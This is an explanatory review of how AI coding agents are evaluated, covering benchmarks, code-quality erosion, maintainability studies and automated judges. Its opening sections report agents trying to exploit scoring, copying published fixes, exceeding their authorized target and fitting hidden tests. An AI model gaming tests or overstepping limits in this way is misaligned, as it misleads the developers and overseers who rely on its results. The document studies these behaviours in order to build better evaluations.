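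*SWE-Marathon* (2026) also found that agents tried to exploit the scoring on very long tasks. They did so at least once on 15 of the 20 tasks the researchers audited, but no attempt earned a reward. The attempts used only 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task. Low success rates partly reflect how well researchers protect their tests, and a company's ordinary test suite may be less protected.

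OpenAI also reports an improvement. It says that in its own test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The test measures whether a model respects the limits of a task, but not whether the finished program works.

Cursor found that agents had become more likely to look up a published fix instead of working one out. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used an AI auditor to examine 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had found the published fix. When Cursor blocked most internet access and removed the project's history, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Cursor sells a competing model, Composer 2.5, and reported that its score fell even more, from 74.7% to 54.0%.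 Held-out tests can't detect this shortcut, because a copied fix passes them too.

The agents' transcripts sometimes show what they were trying to do. In one example that Snorkel AI (2026) published from its own benchmark, GPT-5.5 planned to make its program accept several names for the same settings, so that it would work with whichever name the hidden tests used. That could raise the score, but it would leave the program's maintainers with extra names that nobody had asked for. Transcripts are less useful when an agent doesn't write down its reasons.

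### Tests that are harder to fit

Testing combinations of features needn't take thousands of tests. A test that uses five features covers ten pairs, so 21 well-chosen tests could cover all 190 pairs in a program with 20 features. Such tests would have exposed the fault in the database that couldn't group joined tables. But they can still miss faults, because two features can interact in more than one way and some faults appear only when three or more features are combined. The tests can also leave out a whole kind of input. Claude's compiler passed more than 97% of SpecBench's tests that combine valid C features, but it still accepted programs that it should have rejected.

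Random inputs don't depend on anyone's idea of what to test, and an agent can't store the answers in advance. Regehr found 11 bugs in Claude's compiler this way. Random testing needs something to check the output against, such as a second compiler, and it covers only the kinds of input the generator produces. Regehr's random programs were all valid C, so they couldn't reveal that the compiler accepted invalid programs. Purely random inputs also tend to miss rare cases. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), an agent designed test inputs for 41 recent competition problems that exposed more faulty solutions than the same number of easily generated random inputs.

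A second agent can write tests without seeing the first agent's code. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) planted 46 faults in three small services. Tests written by an agent with a fresh context caught more of the faults than tests written by the agent that had built the services. Using a model from another company brought no further improvement. The second agent occasionally misread the specification and wrote a test that rejected correct behavior, so someone still has to check the failed tests.

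Sion and April recommend that the builder see only a failing input and what the program did with it, never the tests themselves. Even so, every reported failure in effect becomes a visible test, so a team that reports failures from the same held-out tests for months will need new tests.

The last check is to use the program for its real purpose. In an earlier study, Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up 43 routines that run on graphics chips. In 73.8% of the results, the routine was faster on its own, but the AI training that used it either got no faster or failed. Some of this may have been honest work with little effect. If a routine takes up 2% of the training time, doubling its speed saves only 1%, which normal variation between runs can easily hide. Asking the agents to review their own work for reward hacking helped in some versions of the experiment, but on a second set of tasks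 it sometimes made the problem worse.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) explains why real use can reveal faults that any test suite would miss. The written requirements may differ from what people want, and the real environment may differ from the one the developers assumed. A test author who works from the same documents will repeat both mistakes. But real use reveals faults slowly, users suffer the failures, and some features may go unused for a long time.

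## What happens to the code when agents extend their own programs

Tests check what people want from a program today, so they can't show how much work future requests will take. Suppose a club's "members" program calculates fees for three types of membership and two ways of paying. A programmer could write a separate branch for each of the six combinations, or store three prices and two surcharges and add the relevant pair. Both versions charge the right fees and pass the same tests. If the club later has six types of membership and four ways of paying, the first version needs 24 branches, while the second needs ten stored numbers.

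In most benchmarks, the agent never has to deal with such consequences, because researchers score each task separately and start the next one from somebody else's code.

### How SlopCodeBench works

In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents repeatedly extend their own programs. ("Slop" is slang for low-quality AI output.) The benchmark has 36 problems, each divided into three to eight steps called checkpoints, for a total of 196. At the first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it gets a new specification and its previous code, but not the earlier conversation, so it has to work out from the code how the program works.

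The specifications describe only what a user would see, such as the commands and their output. The agent decides how to organize the code. It never sees the tests and has only a few examples to go by.

One of the problems is a tool for searching through source code:

1. The tool searches Python files for an exact piece of text or for a regular expression, which describes a pattern of characters, such as any four digits in a row.
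2. It also has to search JavaScript and C++ files.
3. It has to search by the structure of the code. For example, the pattern "print($X)" should find every use of the print function, whatever is between the parentheses.
4. It has to select matches by more detailed rules and correct the code it finds automatically.
5. It has to support Go, Rust and Java too.

At the first checkpoint, the agent isn't told that other languages will follow. If it mixes details about Python into the search code, it will have to rewrite much of that code at checkpoints 2 and 5, whereas keeping them separate lets it add a language without touching the rest. Any program that relies entirely on regular expressions will have trouble at checkpoint 3, because regular expressions can't reliably follow the nested structure of code. In one agent's final version, a single 117-line function handled every kind of search, with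 a branch for each.

Orlanski and colleagues report three pass rates. The strict rate requires a program to pass every test for the current checkpoint and all earlier ones, so a program with an uncorrected mistake at checkpoint 2 also fails the later checkpoints. The isolated rate leaves out the tests from earlier checkpoints. The core rate counts only the tests for what the new specification explicitly mentions or shows.

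### Verbosity and structural erosion

The researchers also measured the code itself, in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = lines that are wasteful, duplicated or both ÷ all lines of code

Verbosity is the share of a program's lines that are wasteful, duplicated, or both. A tool finds wasteful lines by looking for 137 patterns, such as checking whether a list is empty before a loop that would do nothing with an empty list anyway. If a 100-line program has 30 wasteful lines and 20 duplicates, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is 40 ÷ 100, or 0.40.

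Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. It uses cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent routes through a function. A function that makes no decisions has a complexity of 1, and each "if" or loop adds 1. Orlanski and colleagues combine this with the function's length to get its mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

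erosion = mass of the functions with a complexity above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20 and four 25-line functions, each with a complexity of 4. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200. Each small one has a mass of 4 × √25 = 20, so the four total 80. Only the large function is above the cutoff, so the erosion is 200 ÷ 280, or about 0.71.

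Because of the cutoff, a programmer can improve the score without improving the program much. Dividing the large function, which contains 19 decisions, into four functions with complexities of 6, 6, 6 and 5 would reduce the erosion to zero, but the program would still contain the same 19 decisions. The code will be easier for the next programmer to work on if each new function does a job that makes sense by itself, but cutting the large function every 25 lines may make the code harder to follow than before.

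### Most programs got worse

None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 had the best strict pass rate, at 14.8% (29 of the 196 checkpoints). Its isolated rate was 28.1% and its core rate was 66.8%, so it often got the main features right but missed less obvious requirements.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Some increase is natural in a growing program, but the average complexity of a program's most complicated function also rose, from 27.5 to 69.

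For example, in forge, a program that manages computing resources, Opus 4.7 let the main function grow from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. By the formula above, the function's mass went from about 80 to about 1,425. The first version used Python's standard tool for reading the options that a user types. Opus 4.7 later replaced it with its own code, which had to accept each option in two forms, such as "--role admin" and "--role=admin". It wrote 14 nearly identical branches for seven options, when one shared function would have been enough.

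Most of the rise in verbosity comes from this kind of repetition. The duplicated share of the code grew by 96%, while the density of wasteful patterns hardly changed.

To find out whether these scores were unusual, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects on GitHub. The human projects averaged 0.19 for verbosity and 0.34 for erosion, compared with 0.44 and 0.68 for the agents' programs. Hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars scored about the same as famous ones with over 10,000.

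The researchers also report that erosion grew five times as fast in the agents' programs as in the human projects. That comparison is less convincing because the steps differ in size. Each checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small, new program, while the researchers sampled up to 30 commits from each human project's history, which could span many years. Human code also got worse over time. Verbosity rose in 68% of the human projects with enough data, not far below the agents' 75.5%, and erosion rose in 53%.

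Code can also have a high verbosity score for a good reason. Transformers, a popular library of AI models, scores 0.45 because it contains a separate, largely repeated implementation for each family of models. The agents had little reason to structure their code well, since their instructions were to write a program that fully meets the specification, followed by "That is all you need to do." Most of the human programmers, by contrast, probably expected to work on their code again.

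### Better instructions give a better start

Orlanski and colleagues tried two other prompts with three OpenAI models. One listed habits to avoid, such as giant functions, deep nesting and needless checks. The other told the agent to plan first, write a simple solution and then clean it up.

Both prompts improved the code. With the list of bad habits, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. The programs started out better, but most still declined as fast as before, by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. That would add up to about 9 points over the seven steps of the longest problems. Only GPT-5.4 with the list of bad habits ended with better code than it started with.

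The prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12.1% on average and may have made the programs less correct. With the list, GPT-5.5's strict pass rate fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, a loss of 11 checkpoints, while GPT-5.3 Codex lost none. The paper reports only one result for each model and prompt, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

### Newer models

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard has results for newer models, but its verbosity scores have changed over time, even for the same runs. An earlier copy of the page listed GPT-5.5 at 0.269 and Opus 4.7 at 0.357, while the current page lists them at 0.319 and 0.481. The current scores match those in the paper, so it makes sense to compare new models with old ones using the current page, but not the earlier copy.

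One column on the current page is supposed to show the share of wasteful lines, and gives 82.6% for GPT-6 Astra. It probably measures something else, because verbosity includes all wasteful lines and Astra's verbosity is only 15.8%. The definition of verbosity may also still be changing, since the researchers' measuring tool, *scb-check*, now also counts lines that break certain structural rules.

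The table shows some of the current results. The effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Model and effort setting | Strict pass rate | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, high | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 | $2.17 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
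| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-6 Sol, extra high | 13.3% | 0.75 | 0.36 | $2.64 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| Human projects (from the paper) | – | 0.34 | 0.19 | – |

Anthropic's models have clearly improved on both measures. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 have about half the verbosity of Opus 4.7 and much less erosion, at least at the extra-high setting. The Chinese model GLM 5.3 also does better than GLM 5.1 on both. OpenAI's results are mixed. GPT-6 Astra has half the verbosity of GPT-5.5 but more erosion. At the extra-high setting, its verbosity is slightly below the human average. GPT-6 Sol is worse than GPT-5.5 on both measures.

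Part of the difference comes from the effort setting. Raising Opus 5.5's effort from medium to extra high lowers its erosion from 0.70 to 0.50, but it also quadruples the cost and slightly lowers the strict pass rate. A company that looked only at the tests would choose medium effort and get messier code. The leaderboard doesn't yet include Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

The best strict pass rate has risen only slightly, from 29 checkpoints to 32. This probably understates how much the models have improved. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) describes the pass rates in its own runs of SlopCodeBench as close to saturation, but it counts the share of tests passed rather than the strict rate. A few hard or unclear tests at each checkpoint would be enough to keep the strict rate low.

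### Fewer files and longer functions

Agents also structured their code differently from the human originals in ProgramBench, where they rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Yang and colleagues compared the original programs with the 207 copies that passed at least 75% of their tests. The median copy had 3 files, compared with 15 for the median original. Most copies had all or nearly all their code in one or a handful of files, with no folders.

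Agents also wrote fewer, longer functions. GPT-5.4's copies had 10% as many functions as the originals, and Opus 4.7's had 29%. The average function was 62% longer than in the originals for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only 8% longer for GPT-5.4.

But 85% of the copies were shorter than the programs they copied, and their median length was 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals. Part of the difference is probably missing behavior, since a copy could fail a quarter of its tests and still count. Agents also often chose Python, which usually needs fewer lines than C or Go. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that agents always write too much. FastRender had 80 times as many lines as its one-agent rival, but a single agent that writes a program in one go may well write a short one. In SlopCodeBench, the bloat built up as agents kept extending their own code.

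A person can find their way around 1,000 lines in one file without much trouble, so a single file isn't necessarily a mistake. It becomes a problem if the program grows to 20,000 lines and nobody divides it up.

### Why agents write code like this

Three common explanations for over-complicated code are that training rewards models for passing tests, that the agent faces no penalty for writing extra code, and that it sees only part of the codebase at a time.

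The training explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of AI-written code, notes that popular benchmarks such as SWE-bench have no automatic check for quality, so researchers have to score quality afterwards. If companies train their models on similar tasks, a tidy solution and a messy one would earn the same reward, but outsiders don't know exactly what the companies reward. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, penalizing only one for complexity, and compare their code.

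There is better evidence that agents write simpler code when they get feedback on which functions are too complex. Chapados and colleagues added a tool that measured the code after each change. If a function's complexity was above 6, the tool flagged the function and prompted the agent to simplify it. Other agents got the same general advice about clean code at the same points, but no measurements.

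With only the advice, three of the four models ended SlopCodeBench with an average erosion between 0.43 and 0.70, while the fourth, Claude Haiku 5.5, got down to about 0.05. With the measurements, erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint. Orlanski and colleagues' instructions at the start of each checkpoint hadn't stopped the decline, but specific feedback after each change did.

Much of the improvement came from splitting functions. When Chapados and colleagues merged functions that were used only once back into the code that called them, more than 80% of the difference in erosion disappeared for the three models. But those models' programs also had 14% to 21% fewer branches in total, so the agents had simplified some of the logic too. The researchers checked 20 of the largest improvements by hand and found that 17 divided the code into parts with a clear purpose.

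The measurements made no clear difference to the share of hidden tests the programs passed, so the models could write much simpler code than they normally do without an obvious loss of correctness. The experiment can't show whether their usual habits come from training or from a prompt that asks only for a working program. Some agents got a list of untested lines instead of a list of complex functions. Three of the four models then wrote code that was slightly more eroded than with the advice alone, so more attention to tests evidently doesn't make code simpler by itself.

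The idea that agents see too little of the codebase has the weakest support. It would explain some of the duplication in SlopCodeBench, because an agent that starts each checkpoint without its earlier conversation may not know it has already written a suitable function. But it can't easily explain forge, where the 14 similar branches were next to each other in a function the agent was editing. Researchers could test the idea by rerunning the same problems, letting the agents keep their conversations, and checking whether the programs contain fewer duplicates.

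### Does structure matter if agents do the maintenance?

Much of the advice about clean code exists because people forget things and get lost in long functions. An agent can read a 240-line function in seconds. If it can also change the function safely, the program's owner may have no reason to care what the code looks like. Rašić has never read his browser's 400,000 lines of code, and Claude was still adding features after seven weeks.

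SlopCodeBench seems to contradict this view. Between the first and last checkpoints, the average cost of a checkpoint rose 2.2-fold, and the core pass rate, which measures how often agents got the main features right, fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. The fall in correctness is more serious than the rise in cost, which hardly matters because even Fable 5.1 averages only about $8 per checkpoint, much less than a programmer would charge to add a feature.

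But messy code may not be the main cause. Later checkpoints can be harder, and any larger program takes more reading. Orlanski and colleagues calculated how well different measures predicted results at the next checkpoint. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Erosion had almost no correlation with the next pass rate (−0.018) and a correlation of 0.167 with the next cost. The number of lines predicted both better (−0.212 and 0.502), with longer programs tending to have lower pass rates and higher costs. Unnecessary lines could still do harm by making a program longer, but a program may also be long because it has to do more.

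*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) tested the effect of structure more directly. The study used six pairs of codebases that behaved the same but differed in tidiness. Agents created the pairs by either cleaning up messy code or making tidy code messy. Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.6, then did 33 tasks ten times on each version.

The agent passed nearly the same share of tests on the tidy code (91.3%) as on the messy code (92.1%). On the tidy code it used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often. The benefit varied a lot. In one task, the tidy version had small named functions in place of two huge ones, and the agent read 35% fewer tokens because it could search for the right place. In another, the cleanup had spread the code over more functions without simplifying the main part, and the agent read 8% more. Trivedi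 and Schmitt work for SonarSource and used its software to decide what counts as tidy, so the company had an interest in a larger benefit than they found.

These tasks were single changes. Two other experiments tested whether agents do worse when they build on an agent's work. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed functions from real projects, had agents rewrite them, and kept only the versions that passed the existing tests. Agents then attempted a second task, starting from either the original human code or the agent's version. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, agents solved fewer tasks when they started from the agent's version, by up to 13.1 percentage points.

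One clue to the difference was whether the agent's first version handled errors and invalid input differently from the human code. For example, it might return an empty value where the human code stopped with an error. But an AI judge traced only about a fifth of the failures to such mismatches. The first version's complexity and length didn't explain the difference. The human code may also have had an advantage because the tests for the second task came from the human project.

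*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used series of three real changes from 50 Python projects as tasks for an agent. The agent attempted the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. Its success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when it started from its own code. The difference was 14 points when the tests for earlier tasks also had to pass.

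Most of that difference came from earlier failures. In 68% of cases, the agent's code was already failing tests for an earlier task when the next task began, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with all the tests passing. In one project, an agent wrote faulty logic for the first task, then reused it in the second and failed again. When the inherited code passed all earlier tests, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers' code (56.6% against 54.3%, a difference that could be due to chance).

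Patel and colleagues found a disadvantage even though the code they used had passed its tests. Their second task always involved the functions that the agent had just rewritten, so any small difference in behavior was more likely to matter. In the series that Pan and colleagues used, 39% of the later tasks changed no file that an earlier task had changed. Both experiments suggest that what the code does affects the next agent more than how it is organized. An owner who leaves maintenance to agents should therefore worry first about whether each change works, including in error cases that the tests don't cover.

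There is less evidence from everyday use. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 pull requests from five commercial agents and comparable human programmers. Over 90 days, no agent's code needed more maintenance per line than the human code. But a per-line measure doesn't capture the extra work created by unnecessary lines. If an agent writes 200 lines for a job that needs 100, the code takes twice as much maintenance at the same rate per line. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a review of studies and other reports, found that 15 of 19 reports on long-term maintainability were negative, though many reports on the subject asserted a problem without measuring it.

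These experiments cover only a short part of a program's life. Pan and colleagues used three tasks in a row, on projects with a median of 1,744 lines, and SlopCodeBench's longest problems have eight checkpoints. By comparison, a single Linux release included 14,344 changes. Chapados and colleagues expect structure to matter more in larger programs, and propose a benchmark with long series of changes to code written with and without their feedback. Until someone runs such a test, we won't know whether agents can still work with their own code after a thousand changes.

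## Changes to existing codebases: passing tests and satisfying maintainers

An agent changing a program that other people maintain has to fit its work to the decisions they have already made, whereas an agent writing a new program can organize the code as it likes.

Suppose "members" has grown into a program of 300,000 lines that hundreds of clubs use, and a user asks for a way to pause a membership while someone is abroad. Storing the pause is easy, but the agent also has to find every place where the program treats a person as a member. A search for the word "member" will find some of them, but it could miss the code that prints door cards, which may only check whether the person has paid this year.

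The project probably also has conventions that the request doesn't mention. For example, all emails may have to go through one function that skips people who have unsubscribed. If the agent writes its own code to email confirmation of a pause, a test will show that the email arrives, but people who have unsubscribed will get it too. The change could also break a distant part of the code, such as a yearly report that divides the club's income by the number of members.

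The programmer who asked for the feature may not know any of this, but the maintainers do. They'll have to look after the code for years, so they may reject a change that works today.

### Why researchers gave up on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 fixes, in August 2024, and it became the usual way to compare coding agents. In *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026), OpenAI advised against using the benchmark, because models had seen some of the tasks in training and some of the tests rejected correct code.

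OpenAI checked 138 tasks that its model o3 couldn't solve reliably and found faulty tests in 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole set. To score well above 84%, a model would therefore have to pass some tests that a correct fix can fail, which it could do by luck or by remembering the original fix.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but reported in July that many of its tasks were broken too. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that every published leaderboard should include the results of an audit, including any requirements that the tests assume but the task doesn't mention. He also wants a second score that counts only the sound tasks.

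### Larger changes and accidental damage

DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects. According to Epoch AI, its creators wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so models are less likely to have seen them. The agent has no internet access, and a hand-written program checks what the changed software does, regardless of how the agent named or structured its code. One task is to extend a small programming language so that users can select items at regular intervals in a list, such as every second item.

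*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that solutions to DeepSWE tasks need about 5.5 times as many lines as those in SWE-bench Pro. It also reports that GPT-5.5 led in mid-2026 with 70%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 with 58%. By the autumn, a score of 73.8% on DeepSWE version 1.1 ranked only ninth on a list by LLM Reference, so the benchmark may soon be too easy to distinguish the best models.

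In *LongCLI-Bench*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) also measured what agents broke. They collected more than 1,000 university assignments and real workflows, and kept 20 that were too hard for Codex. Some tasks involve writing a new program, and others involve fixing, extending or reorganizing an existing one. The average task involves 104 files and more than 15,000 lines, and would take an expert more than 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. One set of tests checks the new requirements, and another checks that what worked before still works.

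Claude Opus 4.6 tied with Opus 4.5 for first place, at 16.7%. It made three attempts at each task, for a total of 60. It met all the new requirements in 12 attempts, and in 10 of those it also broke nothing. It broke something in 13 of the 60. Its average score on the tests for old behavior was still 99.1%, so most of the old program worked after a typical attempt. But even a small failure can matter to a club if it affects the backups.

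DeepSeek-V3.1 broke things least often, in about 12% of attempts, probably because it got so little done. The rate of accidental damage is only meaningful alongside the success rate, since an agent can avoid breaking anything by making no changes.

Opus 4.6 averaged less than 18 minutes per attempt. When it got the test results and two more rounds to correct its work, its pass rate rose to 55%. A plan written by a person, with no code in it, raised the rate to 58.3% in a single round. The agent could evidently write much of the code these tasks needed but was bad at planning the work. Feng and colleagues tested models from early 2026, and newer ones would probably do much better.

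### What maintainers would merge

Even these tests measure only whether a change works. To find out how often maintainers would accept AI-written changes, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the Python projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches (sets of changed lines) for 95 issues, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

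The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes. Their projects had already merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR uses this rate as its human baseline and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. For example, if the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate would be 50%.

After the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the share of tasks with a patch they would accept was only a third to a half of the share with a patch that passed.

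The adjustment is based on only 47 patches, so the true baseline could easily be anywhere from 55% to 81%, and an adjusted rate of 50% could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The low baseline also shows how much reviewers differ, since the maintainers thought the average human fix was about 90% of the way to being mergeable.

Maintainers gave one of three main reasons for each rejection: the patch didn't properly solve the problem, it broke other code, or its code was poor. The Decoder emphasizes that many rejections were for functional errors the tests had missed. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 turned many outright failures into patches whose only fault was poor code, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly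 improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than Anthropic's models of the time.

These results are dated, because the newest model in the study, Sonnet 4.5, came out in 2025. The comparison with people was also uneven, because the agents had only one attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch after a review. However, METR asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents.

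In an earlier study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of the patches and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the human-written tests, but none of those four included adequate tests, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed. The original programmers had needed 1.3 hours on average to do the whole task, so an unmergeable patch could still save time.

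### Basic and tasteful solves

Experienced maintainers can't review every patch from every new model, so Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* uses AI judges instead. Its 100 tasks come from 12 open-source projects, which range from 148,000 to 3.8 million lines of code. The instructions resemble messages from a colleague. In one, the colleague reports a database backlog that grows for hours until someone restarts the system, and asks the agent to find out why. That message has 549 characters, while a comparable task in SWE-bench Pro has 5,888 and lists the functions the agent should write.

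Short instructions allow many designs, so fixed tests could reject a good solution. For feature tasks, a separate agent therefore writes tests to suit each solution, following an expert-written guide that the agent that wrote the solution never sees. A solution that passes all the tests counts as a basic solve.

To count as a tasteful solve, a patch must also meet the task's own quality criteria, avoid unnecessary code, follow the project's practices and compare reasonably well with an expert's solution. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, compare the patches, checking, for example, whether the agent changed more than it needed to and whether it used the project's existing libraries. Snorkel AI requires an average score above 2 out of 5, which isn't a high standard.

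In July 2026, Ehrenberg reported in *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* that GPT-5.5 led on basic solves, producing working solutions for 56.8% of tasks, compared with 46.5% for Fable 5. But only 15.9% of tasks were tasteful solves, meaning the judge found the solution acceptable, compared with 29.1% for Fable 5.

Three weeks later, the results for the same models looked quite different. The table compares the 7 July scores with the current leaderboard. The last column gives tasteful solves as a share of basic solves.

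| Model | Scores from | Basic | Tasteful | Tasteful ÷ basic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 July | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | Current | 52.6% | 29.5% | 56% |
| Fable 5 | 7 July | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| Fable 5 | Current | 53.7% | 34.7% | 65% |
| Opus 4.8 | 7 July | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
| Opus 4.8 | Current | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
| Fable 5.1 | Current | 57.9% | 34.7% | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Current | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
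| Opus 5.5 | Current | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |

GPT-5.5's tasteful score nearly doubled, although the model hadn't changed. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that Snorkel AI changed the benchmark by replacing a single AI judge with the current two, running each model three times, testing the top models at every effort setting, and counting 95 tasks instead of 88. The two judges give scores about 4% lower on average, so they don't explain a general rise, but the earlier judge may have scored GPT-5.5's style especially harshly. The higher score could also come from a higher effort setting. Snorkel AI could check whether the change of judges raised the score by having the old and new judges score the same patches.

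The July scores are therefore weak evidence that GPT-5.5 writes much less acceptable code than Fable 5. There is stronger evidence that working code is often not acceptable. Even for Opus 5.5, the current leader, more than a third of working solutions fail at least one of the quality checks.

Agents also sometimes look for the published fix, so Snorkel AI now blocks their access to most of the internet and leaves out tasks where a top model succeeded in cheating.

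The best models often succeed on different tasks. At the end of July, Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had tasteful solves on 33 tasks, but only 13 tasks were solved tastefully by all three. At least one of them succeeded on 55, so a team that ran all three would do far better than with any one of them, provided it could recognize the best patch for each task.

### How far to trust an automated judge

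Human reviewers aren't a very reliable standard either. *Towards A Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation using an LLM-as-a-Judge* reports agreement between human reviewers of 0.307, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the reviewers shared a good list of criteria, they agreed much more often. An AI judge can apply such a list to thousands of patches.

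But consistent judges can still be wrong. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) warns that a model that only reads a patch may judge it by its style instead of by whether it works. It also notes that criteria based only on the problem description can miss a project's own conventions. In the "members" example, such criteria might require a confirmation email but not the function that excludes people who have unsubscribed.

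Senior SWE-Bench reduces the first problem by also running tests, and the second by showing the judges an expert's solution. But a judge may then mark down a good design because it differs from the expert's. The judges are also older and weaker than many of the models they assess. Snorkel AI says it checked their scores against those of human reviewers, which is reassuring, but judges that agree with humans on ordinary patches may still disagree with them on an unusual one.

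There is also no human score to compare with. In a forum discussion titled *Senior SWE-Bench*, started by matt_d, one user asked what a competent person was supposed to score. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human fixes they saw, so a competent person would probably score well below 100%. To find out, Snorkel AI could have experienced contributors write second solutions, mix these with the agents' patches, and have maintainers and AI judges score them all. That would also show which models' patches the AI judges overrate.

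An automated judge can probably show that a new model writes tidier code than an old one, but it isn't precise enough to rank models two or three points apart or to decide on its own whether to merge a change.

### FrontierCode

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, had maintainers write the grading criteria. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task. They divided their criteria into blockers, which a change must meet to be merged, and less serious points such as readability. A solution that fails any blocker gets zero. Otherwise, its score depends on how many criteria it meets and their weights.

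Software checks many of the criteria directly. For example, it can reject a patch that changes files it shouldn't touch. It also runs the agent's own tests on the original code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there can't be testing the fix. A language model judges the criteria that software can't check, such as whether the code follows the project's conventions.

To make sure the criteria weren't too loose, the maintainers tried to get a good score with deliberately bad solutions. They also wrote valid alternatives to their own solutions to see whether the criteria would wrongly reject them. The second check addresses the main weakness of comparing every patch with one expert's answer.

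In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* introduced larger tasks with 43% more blockers. Many of the criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

The harder version separates models more clearly. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on the previous version to 45.5% on the new one, and GPT-6 Astra fell from 53.3% to 42.8%. Kimi K3 fell much further, from 44.2% to 17.7%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best result in its own comparison. Since a solution can't score more than 100%, that average means Fable 5.2 cleared all the blockers in at least 49.1% of its attempts.

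Some of the changes that people originally wrote for these projects would probably fail the benchmark too. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, partly because Cognition's reviewers often found rare cases that the original handled wrongly.

Other tests produce different rankings. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) had engineers write 100 change requests for 87 projects, also with blockers. The typical request is 148 words long, and its solution changes 471 lines. Opus 5.5 scored 67.3%, GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, and Fable 5.1 only 46.5%, although Fable 5.1 is just a few points behind the other two on Senior SWE-Bench. On 80 of the tasks, no model got full marks in all five attempts, so a maintainer who was happy with an agent's last patch should still read the next one.

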